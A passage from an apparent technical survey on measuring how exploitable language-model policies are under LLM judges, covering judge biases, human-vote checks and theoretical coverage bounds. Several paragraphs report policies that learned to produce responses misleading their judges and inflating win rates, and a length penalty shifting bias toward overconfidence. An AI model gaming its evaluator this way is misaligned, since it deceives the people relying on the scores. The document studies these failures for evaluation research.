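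In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, this correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 81% to 95%. But the Arena ranking in that comparison was already corrected for style, so the improvement doesn't show that people are indifferent to length. A length-controlled score is a win rate in a different game, where length doesn't count. If people prefer fuller answers, the correction removes part of a real preference. It is also least reliable for a best response, which may be much longer than the answers used to fit the regression. Reporting the score with and without the correction shows how much of the competitor's margin depends on length.

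A more direct test changes a response's style but keeps its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this by pairing a formatted answer with one in plain prose. The formatted answer originally always came first, so the judge's preference for formatting couldn't be distinguished from its position bias. The researchers therefore added 50 pairs in the opposite order. An evaluator could likewise strip formatting or padding from the best responses found by a search and check how much of the win rate remains.

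Correcting for length alone can shift the bias to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. *Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The evaluator has to check the responses that optimisation produces, which here are the best ones the search or exploiter found.

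### False cycles

Suppose people rank three answers consistently and π always gives the best one. If the judge gets the comparison between the best and the worst backwards, its preferences form a cycle, and the search returns the worst answer as the best response to π. Repeating each comparison in the cycle several times, with the answers in both orders, will remove cycles caused by chance or by the order of the answers.

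*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that GPT-4-Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistencies when it judged each pair of responses in both orders than when it judged them in one order chosen at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is far more sensitive to order, produced slightly more when it judged both orders. Some inconsistencies remained even where swapping the order changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. Repeating the judgments can't remove these, and only human votes can show whether people share them.

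In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that such inconsistency often does little harm. They asked six models to compare school texts and student essays that already had human ratings. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the two texts switched order for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ratings, but for 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma 3 4B kept 22% of its verdicts overall, yet its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

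This is good evidence that an inconsistent judge can still rank texts, but weaker evidence that it can measure exploitability. One error on a close pair adds only a small margin, but when π is near the von Neumann winner, its strongest competitors are all closely matched with it. The search then consists mostly of close comparisons and selects those where the judge errs in the competitor's favour.

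Removing inconsistent preferences from the judge's training data isn't a safe remedy either. When Yu and colleagues did this, the share of responses in non-transitive loops fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. Filtering can also delete real cycles, such as those in Condorcet's population, which are the reason to seek a von Neumann winner.

### How a judge differs from the people it represents

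On the AlpacaEval data that Yu and colleagues use, human annotators agree with each other 65.7% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Max agrees with them 68.9% of the time. The higher figure doesn't make the model a better measure of people's preferences than people are, because a judge can get a higher figure by always picking the majority's answer. If 70% of people prefer one answer, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, while a judge that picks that answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

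If a judge always picked the answer most people prefer, a response that 70% of people prefer to π would appear to win every time, giving an exploitability of 0.50 instead of 0.20. The judge's probabilities need to match the shares of human votes. Among comparisons where it gives one answer a 70% chance, about 70% of the votes should go to that answer.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

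effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel has ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors is 0.21, so the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are each 91% to 93% accurate on a standard test, but their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that supplies EGPO's prompts, the three models' average accuracy drops to 71% and their errors are just as strongly correlated.

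Counting every vote as independent also makes error bars too narrow. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between sets of responses, a significant difference was no longer significant when each pair of responses counted as one observation. Even a different kind of model may not be an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models agree with each other more than with human labels.

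### The training judge or a separate one

Evaluating a model with the judge used to train it tests whether the optimisation worked. The EGPO paper by Zhou and colleagues and the COMAL paper both do this. If a competitor beats π by a wide margin under the training judge, training has not solved the unregularised game. If a thorough search finds no such competitor, the optimisation may have worked, but people may still prefer other answers.

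Evaluating the policy with a separate judge tests whether the result transfers. If a competitor beats the policy by a large margin under that judge, training may have failed, or it may have succeeded in a game with different preferences. Running the search for competitors under both judges helps to distinguish these explanations. If the large margin appears only under the separate judge, the policy has probably fitted the training judge's particular preferences.

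The evaluator can also choose the competitor with one judge and score it with another. The final win rate is still a valid lower bound on exploitability under the second judge. But if the competitor loses under the second judge, that judge may still prefer another response that the first one rejected.

Success under a separate judge is limited evidence, because a policy can mislead that judge too. The policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges scored very well under the gold-standard judge by producing responses that misled it. The same kind of response also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. One eight-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses.

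*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and sometimes that of models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. Choosing a judge from another provider avoids the same-provider bias. But Hossain and colleagues find that errors are about as strongly correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40), so using different providers doesn't guarantee that judges' errors are independent.

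### Training policies to find the judge's errors

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg search for judges' errors by training two policies to produce comparisons that a set of preference models is likely to get wrong. Human preferences are not available during this training, so the researchers use disagreement among five preference models as a substitute.

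The five models start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and each learns from about 10,000 comparisons on different prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels the comparisons and acts as the oracle, the standard of correctness. As in the game of Pásztor and colleagues, a Follower sees a Leader's answer before writing its own, but here the Follower tries to maximise the variance of the five models' predictions and the Leader tries to minimise it.

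On ordinary held-out comparisons, disagreement among the five models is a useful warning. Their average prediction contradicts the oracle on 24.3% of all comparisons, but on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement. Formenti and colleagues compared the trained policies with the same policies before training. For each pair, the oracle judged each of 1,600 comparisons 11 times. The cutoff in the table is the level of disagreement that a tenth of the untrained pair's comparisons reach.

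| Share of comparisons | Trained pair | Untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Above the cutoff and wrong | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Above the cutoff and wrong, with the oracle's preference more than 0.3 from one half | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, at any level of disagreement | 19.4% | 34.3% |

The trained policies produce about twice as many errors above the cutoff, but far fewer errors overall. Human checking is usually the expensive part of collecting labels, so the error rate among comparisons above the cutoff also matters. It is 29.7% for the trained pair and roughly 44% for the untrained pair. Even a comparison chosen at random from the untrained pair is more likely to be wrong than one above the cutoff from the trained pair. Training therefore produces more of these errors per comparison generated, but fewer per comparison checked.

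The errors are measured against DeepSeek's verdicts rather than human ones, and the method can't detect errors that all five models share. Formenti and colleagues also leave open whether correcting the errors they find would make the preference models more reliable.

In another of their experiments, they froze the Leader, as an evaluator freezes π when training an exploiter. The resulting Follower met every requirement on 28% of prompts in an instruction-following test, compared with 35% for a Follower trained against a changing Leader. The Followers were trained to cause disagreement rather than to win, but the result suggests that a frozen opponent can encourage responses that affect the judge without being useful.

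### Checking the best responses with people

Human votes are too expensive to use throughout the search, but the evaluator can afford them to check its final result. Suppose the search ends with a competitor that beats π 70% of the time under the judge. The evaluator draws 400 new prompts at random, pairs the competitor's response to each with a fresh sample from π, and asks one person per prompt to choose. The voters come from the population the judge is meant to represent. They see the two responses in random order and don't know where either came from. The competitor gets 208 votes, or 52%.

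The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400), or 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 56.9%. The evaluator can still report an exploitability of at least 0.20 under the judge, ignoring sampling error in the judge's figure. The votes don't establish any exploitability under human preferences, because the interval includes 50%. At least 13 of the 20 points in the judge's margin come from the judge's error.

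The upper end of the interval applies only to this competitor. If its true win rate is 52%, about 1,700 votes would give a test at the 5% level a 50% chance of showing that the rate is above one half.

If the competitor had won 65% of the 400 votes, a one-sided 95% confidence bound would put its win rate at 61% or more. The evaluator could then report an exploitability of at least 0.11 under human preferences, even if the judge were unreliable, because the judge was used only to help choose the competitor.

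As with judge calls, one vote on each of many prompts gives a more precise estimate than several votes on each of a few. The prompts should be a random sample, because picking those where the judge's margins are largest would again select for its errors.

A second set of votes, on randomly chosen responses, would show whether the search caused the discrepancy. If the judge and the voters give similar win rates for those responses, but the judge gives 70% and the voters 52% for the selected ones, the judge is accurate on average and the search has selected responses that the judge overrates.

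Human votes on only the judge's favourites will miss responses that the judge underrates. In the four-response game, a search against "always d" would never select a, b or c, because the judge scores them all as losing to d. The evaluator should include some competitors chosen without the judge, such as answers written by people or by models from other developers. If any of these answers were a, b or c, it would win about 90% of the human votes against d.

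## Why a small gap is hard to certify

Even with a judge who makes no errors, a search for a best response can prove that a policy is exploitable but not that its exploitability is small, because the search covers only some of the possible texts. If the best competitor found wins 53% of the time, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.03 but could be as high as 0.5.

### What an upper bound would need

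An upper bound on the gap is a claim about every text, including those no model has ever produced. In the three-response game, an evaluator can establish the bound by measuring three win rates. For texts of 100 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ win rates, so an evaluator has to test some and infer the rest.

If the preference function can be of any form, a policy π's results against some responses don't determine its results against others. Suppose an evaluator has compared a million responses with π, none of which wins more than half the time, and y is a response that neither π nor the search has produced. Under one preference function, y loses to π every time, and under another, it wins every time. Both functions fit all the results so far, and only comparisons that include y can distinguish them. The exploitability of π may be zero under the first function but is 0.5 under the second.

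An assumption about the judge can give an upper bound on exploitability. For example, if the judge never gives any response more than a 70% chance of winning, exploitability is at most 0.2 for every policy. Assuming that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry score helps less, because the evaluator still needs to know the highest score that any text can get.

### The guarantee for Best-of-Nash

The upper bound closest to this problem comes from Hosseini and colleagues. It applies to Best-of-Nash, which draws N candidates from the reference policy and mixes them so that none beats the mixture, according to a preference model. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy, and let C_uni be the universal coverage, the highest coverage that any policy reaches. They prove that:

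gap ≤ 3 × ε × C_uni, provided that N ≥ 4 log(2/ε) × C_uni

The proof has to address two ways a competitor could still beat the mixture. First, the preference model might be wrong about a candidate. The model's error is small on average over reference pairs, but both players may concentrate on pairs that the reference policy rarely produces, which can multiply the error by up to C_uni. Second, the best response might be missing from the candidates. The condition on N makes this unlikely, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 1 / C_uni.

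That last fact follows from the definition of coverage. The coverage of a policy π' is the sum over y of π'(y)² / π_ref(y). This sum is convex in π', so it is largest when π' always gives a single response, and the worst choice is the one the reference policy is least likely to give:

C_uni = 1 / (probability of the rarest response under π_ref)

If one possible text lies at 200 nats, C_uni is at least 10⁸⁷, and the rarest texts are far less likely than that.

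The rarest of K possible responses has a probability of at most 1/K, so C_uni is at least K. With ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 12 × C_uni samples, or at least 12 times the number of possible responses. Its guarantee therefore depends on drawing nearly every response, rather than on inference about responses the sample missed. A gap cannot exceed 1, so with ε = 0.1 the theorem's bound is informative only if C_uni is below 3.3, which allows at most three possible responses.

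If the preference model defines the game being measured, its error no longer matters. But finding a best response at 200 nats by sampling from the reference policy would still take about 10⁸⁷ attempts.

The gap within a set of candidates can't replace the gap over all possible responses. Best-of-Nash makes the gap within the set zero by construction. Hosseini and colleagues report that in 73.8% of their sets of 64 candidates, one response beats all the others according to the preference model, so the algorithm always returns that response. A text outside the 64 could still beat it.

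### Two worlds with the same preference model

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that relies on the preference model can have a gap of at least ε × C_uni / (2√2). The bound for Best-of-Nash is therefore within a factor of about 8.5 of the best possible.

As a numerical example of their construction, suppose the reference policy gives each of 100 responses equally often, so universal coverage is 100. In the preference model, response 1 beats every other response 60% of the time, and all other pairs tie. The true preferences are those of either world A or world B, which both match the model except on responses 1 and 2. People prefer response 1 to response 2 in 80% of comparisons in world A and 40% in world B.

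The model is wrong by 20 percentage points about this pair in both worlds. But only 2 in 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy compare these two responses, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.0028. The algorithm has the same information in both worlds, so it must give response 1 with the same probability p in each. Its gap is then at least 0.2 × (1 − p) in world A and 0.2 × p in world B. The larger of these bounds is smallest at p = 1/2, where the gap is still at least 0.1 in both worlds.

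An evaluator faces the same ambiguity, because the policy that always gives response 1 is a von Neumann winner in world A but has a gap of 0.2 in world B. Asking people to compare responses 1 and 2 would show which world the evaluator is in, but when the responses are text, nobody knows which pair to ask about.

The construction requires the preference in world A to stay below 1, which caps the unavoidable gap at 1/6. The result therefore shows that a small average error can't guarantee that algorithms do well on text, but not that they must do terribly.

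The loss depends less on coverage when a reward model is used. Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier result that the unavoidable loss grows with the square root of the coverage of a single policy, the one chosen for comparison. If that coverage is 100, it multiplies the reward model's error by 10. In a preference game, a universal coverage of 100 multiplies the error by 100, up to a constant, because the policy has to withstand every competitor.

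### What N samples can rule out

Sampling can support a weaker claim, about how much of the reference policy's probability lies on responses that do better than the best one found. Fix a prompt, and suppose a share q of that probability lies on better responses. The chance that N independent samples miss all of them is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If none of 64 samples from the reference policy is better than the best response found, then with 95% confidence the policy produces a better response at most 4.6% of the time. This holds even when the best response found is one of the 64, because the same formula bounds the probability of producing a response better than the best of the samples.

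Averaging over prompts gives a tighter bound. The expected share of responses better than the best of 64 samples is at most 1/65, or 1.5%. With 500 prompts the average varies little, so its 95% upper limit is about 1.7%.

These are statements about probability, not about win rates. The remaining 4.6% could include a response that beats π every time, and a best response would put all its probability there. To bound a competitor's win rate, the evaluator has to limit how far the competitor can depart from the reference policy. A competitor that is at most C times as likely as the reference policy to give any response puts at most 3C/N of its probability on the better responses. If the best response found wins a share b of the time, then:

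win rate ≤ b + (1 − b) × 3C/N

With b = 0.60 and N = 64, a competitor with C = 2 wins at most 64% of the time, and one with C = 10 at most 78%. With C = 22 or more, it could win every time without violating the bound. The bound is even weaker if the cap applies only to the competitor's coverage, which is an average of these ratios. The share on better responses can then be as high as √(3C/N), or 68% for C = 10.

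Noisy win rates require a further allowance, because a better response may get a low estimate by chance and be missed. Suppose each candidate is compared with 32 fresh samples from π, with one yes-or-no verdict per sample. The standard error is at most 8.8 points, so a response whose true win rate is 11 points above the highest estimate has about a 90% chance of getting a higher estimate. Dividing 4.6% by 0.9 gives the corrected claim that at most 5.1% of the reference policy's probability lies on responses more than 11 points above the highest estimate. The winner's curse already inflates that estimate, so adding 11 points may put the threshold above 90%. With 500 comparisons per candidate, the allowance falls to about 3 points.

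### Estimating the regularised gap

The regularised gap looks easier to bound, because its penalty makes very rare responses unattractive to a competitor. It also has a formula that involves only averages. The best response to π in the regularised game earns β log Z + β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where Z is the average of exp(P(y beats π) / β) over responses from the reference policy. As before, the gap is twice the amount by which this exceeds one half:

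gap_β(π) = 2 × [β log Z + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − 1/2]

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves the equivalent form derived earlier, which uses a KL divergence from π to its best response. The formula also reproduces the earlier figure for the three-response game. With β = 0.1 and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as both the policy and the reference policy, β log Z is 0.548 and the gap is 0.096.

To estimate the gap on one prompt, the evaluator:

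1. samples responses from π and averages log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which estimates the KL divergence without bias but requires the log-probabilities of both models;
2. samples N responses from the reference policy and estimates each one's win rate against π;
3. averages exp(win rate / β) over those N responses, takes the logarithm and multiplies by β.

With exact win rates, the result is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of a sample average is below the logarithm of the true average. This usually happens when the sample misses a rare response with a high win rate that contributes heavily to Z.

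Errors in the win rates bias the estimated gap in the opposite direction, because the exponential is convex. If the errors are roughly normal with standard deviation e, they inflate the estimate by about e²/β when N is large. With 32 yes-or-no comparisons per response and β = 0.1, the inflation is about 0.08. Keeping it below 0.01 takes about 250 comparisons per response at β = 0.1 and 2,500 at β = 0.01. The two biases have different causes, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel.

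More comparisons don't reveal responses missing from the sample, and the number of samples needed to find them grows exponentially as β falls. Suppose π equals the reference policy and all its responses are equally good, except for one rare response that beats the others every time. The table shows how rare this response can be while still adding at least 0.2 to the regularised gap, and how many reference samples give a 95% chance of drawing it.

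| β | Probability of the rare response | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.00029 | 10,300 |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate is practical at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01, which is close to the weight of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues use in training. When β is this small, the largest exponential dominates the average, so the estimate of β log Z is close to the highest win rate in the sample minus β log N. The estimator then amounts to a sampling search with a small penalty, and like that search, it can miss strong responses that are too rare to appear in the sample.

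Sampling from π instead can make matters worse. Define the weight W(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π) / β) / π(y). The average of W over responses from π is Z, and the gap becomes:

gap_β(π) = 2β × [log(average of W) − average of log W]

At the regularised solution, W is the same for every response, so even a few samples give an estimated gap of exactly zero. But W also looks constant across samples when π has collapsed onto one response. For example, in the three-response game with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, if a policy gives b almost every time and every sample is b, the estimated gap is zero even though the true regularised gap is 0.80. Drawing half the samples from π and half from the reference policy, and weighting them accordingly, avoids this error when the reference policy gives the missing responses often enough.

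### The same obstacle in offline game learning

A different form of this problem arises in learning a game from a fixed dataset. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) prove that the data must show how each equilibrium strategy fares against every strategy the opponent could use, a condition usually called unilateral coverage. Data on the equilibrium strategies alone are not enough, whereas covering the best policy is enough in a problem with a single decision-maker.

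The proof uses two games in which each player has two actions. Three of the four payoffs are the same in both games. The fourth is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, and it is missing from the dataset. The games have different equilibria, and whatever an algorithm outputs, its gap is at least 0.25 in one of them, no matter how much data it has. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to preference data.

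An evaluator needs data on π's results against every response. For preference games, this requirement isn't much weaker than covering everything. *REBEL* (2024) shows that the unilateral coverage coefficient lies between the largest probability ratio any policy can reach and the square of that ratio. If the data come from the reference policy, the largest ratio is the universal coverage coefficient.

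Some later work relaxes the requirement. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case, and gives an example where much less data is enough. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to language models in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, using a regularised game whose payoff is the log-odds of winning. They keep every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then value each pair of policies using the most or least favourable of these functions.

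An evaluator could use the same method to get a real upper bound, by freezing π and finding the highest win rate that any competitor achieves against it under any of the remaining functions. If the true preference function is among them, no competitor's true win rate against π can exceed this maximum. But nobody can confirm that the true function is among them when the candidates are neural networks. Finding the maximum also requires another search over texts, and an incomplete search would underestimate it.

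Another difficulty is that the usual condition on the data refers to the equilibrium, which is unknown until the game is solved. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this circular. They use a condition from *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) that refers to cases where one player may do anything while the others follow the reference policy. Since the reference policy is known, a researcher can in principle check whether the data satisfy this condition.

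For text, the check would fail. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, the new coverage constant equals the universal coverage. Chen and Zhang's error bound also contains the factor exp(m/β) for m players. With two players and β = 0.01, this is e²⁰⁰, coincidentally also about 10⁸⁷. Their bound and the one in *Beyond Pessimism* shrink in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, faster than the earlier 1/√n, but the faster rate can't make up for a constant this large.

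### Looking for the missing responses

If random samples can't cover the responses, a learner can try to choose which ones to compare. Nan and colleagues construct a game that shows what can happen without this exploration. INPO samples only from its current policy, and in this game its regularised gap is likely to stay above a fixed constant until the number of samples approaches e^(1/(4β)). With β = 0.01, INPO could use 1.8 billion samples and still have at least a 90% chance of a gap above that constant. At β = 0.1 the sample requirement is negligible, since e^2.5 is only about 12.

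The ENPO algorithm adds an explorer that looks for opponents about which the data so far provide little information. The explorer favours responses on which the current policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly, even though the two are hard to tell apart on past comparisons. ENPO's error bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β.

The improvement depends on assumptions that limit the competitors. The set of policies is finite, and the log-probabilities that any two of them assign to a response can differ by at most V/β, for some constant V of at least 1. With V = 1 and β = 0.01, the limit is 100 nats, so if the reference policy is in the set, no policy in the set can always give a text whose log-probability under the reference policy is −200 nats. The algorithm must also find the best explorer exactly, but the version for language models only approximates it. A second algorithm,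 BENPO, has a bound on the sum of the regularised gaps over training, but the bound includes a coefficient that depends on how well past comparisons predict new ones. If the preference function is unrestricted, past comparisons don't predict new ones at all, and the coefficient grows with the number of possible texts.

Exploration seems to help in practice. The language-model version reaches 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with 53.7% for the best INPO setting, but neither figure bounds how far a model is from the von Neumann winner.

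### Claims that the evidence can support

When the possible answers can be listed, as in a multiple-choice test or a task with a fixed set of labels, the evaluator can report the actual gap, with ordinary sampling error.

For open-ended text, the strongest upper bound applies to competitors near a policy that the evaluator can sample. Call this the base policy, and suppose a competitor is at most C times as likely as the base policy to give any response. For any threshold t:

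competitor's win rate ≤ t + C × average over the base policy of max(0, P(y beats π) − t)

The bound holds because the competitor gains over t only on responses that win more than t of the time, and it can be at most C times as likely as the base policy to give them. This bound is sharper than the one from 3C/N because a capped competitor can't always give the best response found. The best t is the win rate that a fraction 1/C of the base policy's responses exceed. Choosing t on one set of samples and computing the average on another avoids the winner's curse.

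Noise is also less of a problem for this bound, because random errors in the win rates can only raise the expected value of max(0, P(y beats π) − t), which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Suppose the base policy's responses win 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each faces 32 yes-or-no comparisons. For a cap of C = 10, the bound is about 73%, compared with 68% if the win rates were known exactly. If the bound has a standard deviation of 20 points across 500 prompts, its 95% upper limit is about 75%. The evaluator could then report with 95% confidence that, for that judge and prompt population, no competitor within this cap has a margin over π of more than 0.25.

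If π was trained to beat the reference policy, using the reference policy as the base gives a smaller bound. When the reference policy's responses win only 30% of the time on average, with the same spread, the bound for C = 10 is about 53%. But a cap of 10 keeps competitors within 2.3 nats of the reference policy, so this bound is not strong evidence that π is nearly unbeatable. Choosing the best of 64 reference samples can make a response up to 64 times as likely, which exceeds the cap, and any policy that training has moved 20 nats away is also excluded. An evaluator can cover different competitors by using π itself as the base, or a mixture of π and several other models.

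A low estimate of the regularised gap is evidence that this gap is small when β is around 0.1 or higher and the evaluator draws thousands of reference samples per prompt. At the much smaller values of β used to train language models, a low estimate shows only that the sample contained no strong competitor. For unrestricted competitors, the evaluator can still report the best margin found and how much searching it took, but cannot establish an upper bound on exploitability that is below 0.5 unless one follows from the judge's own probabilities.
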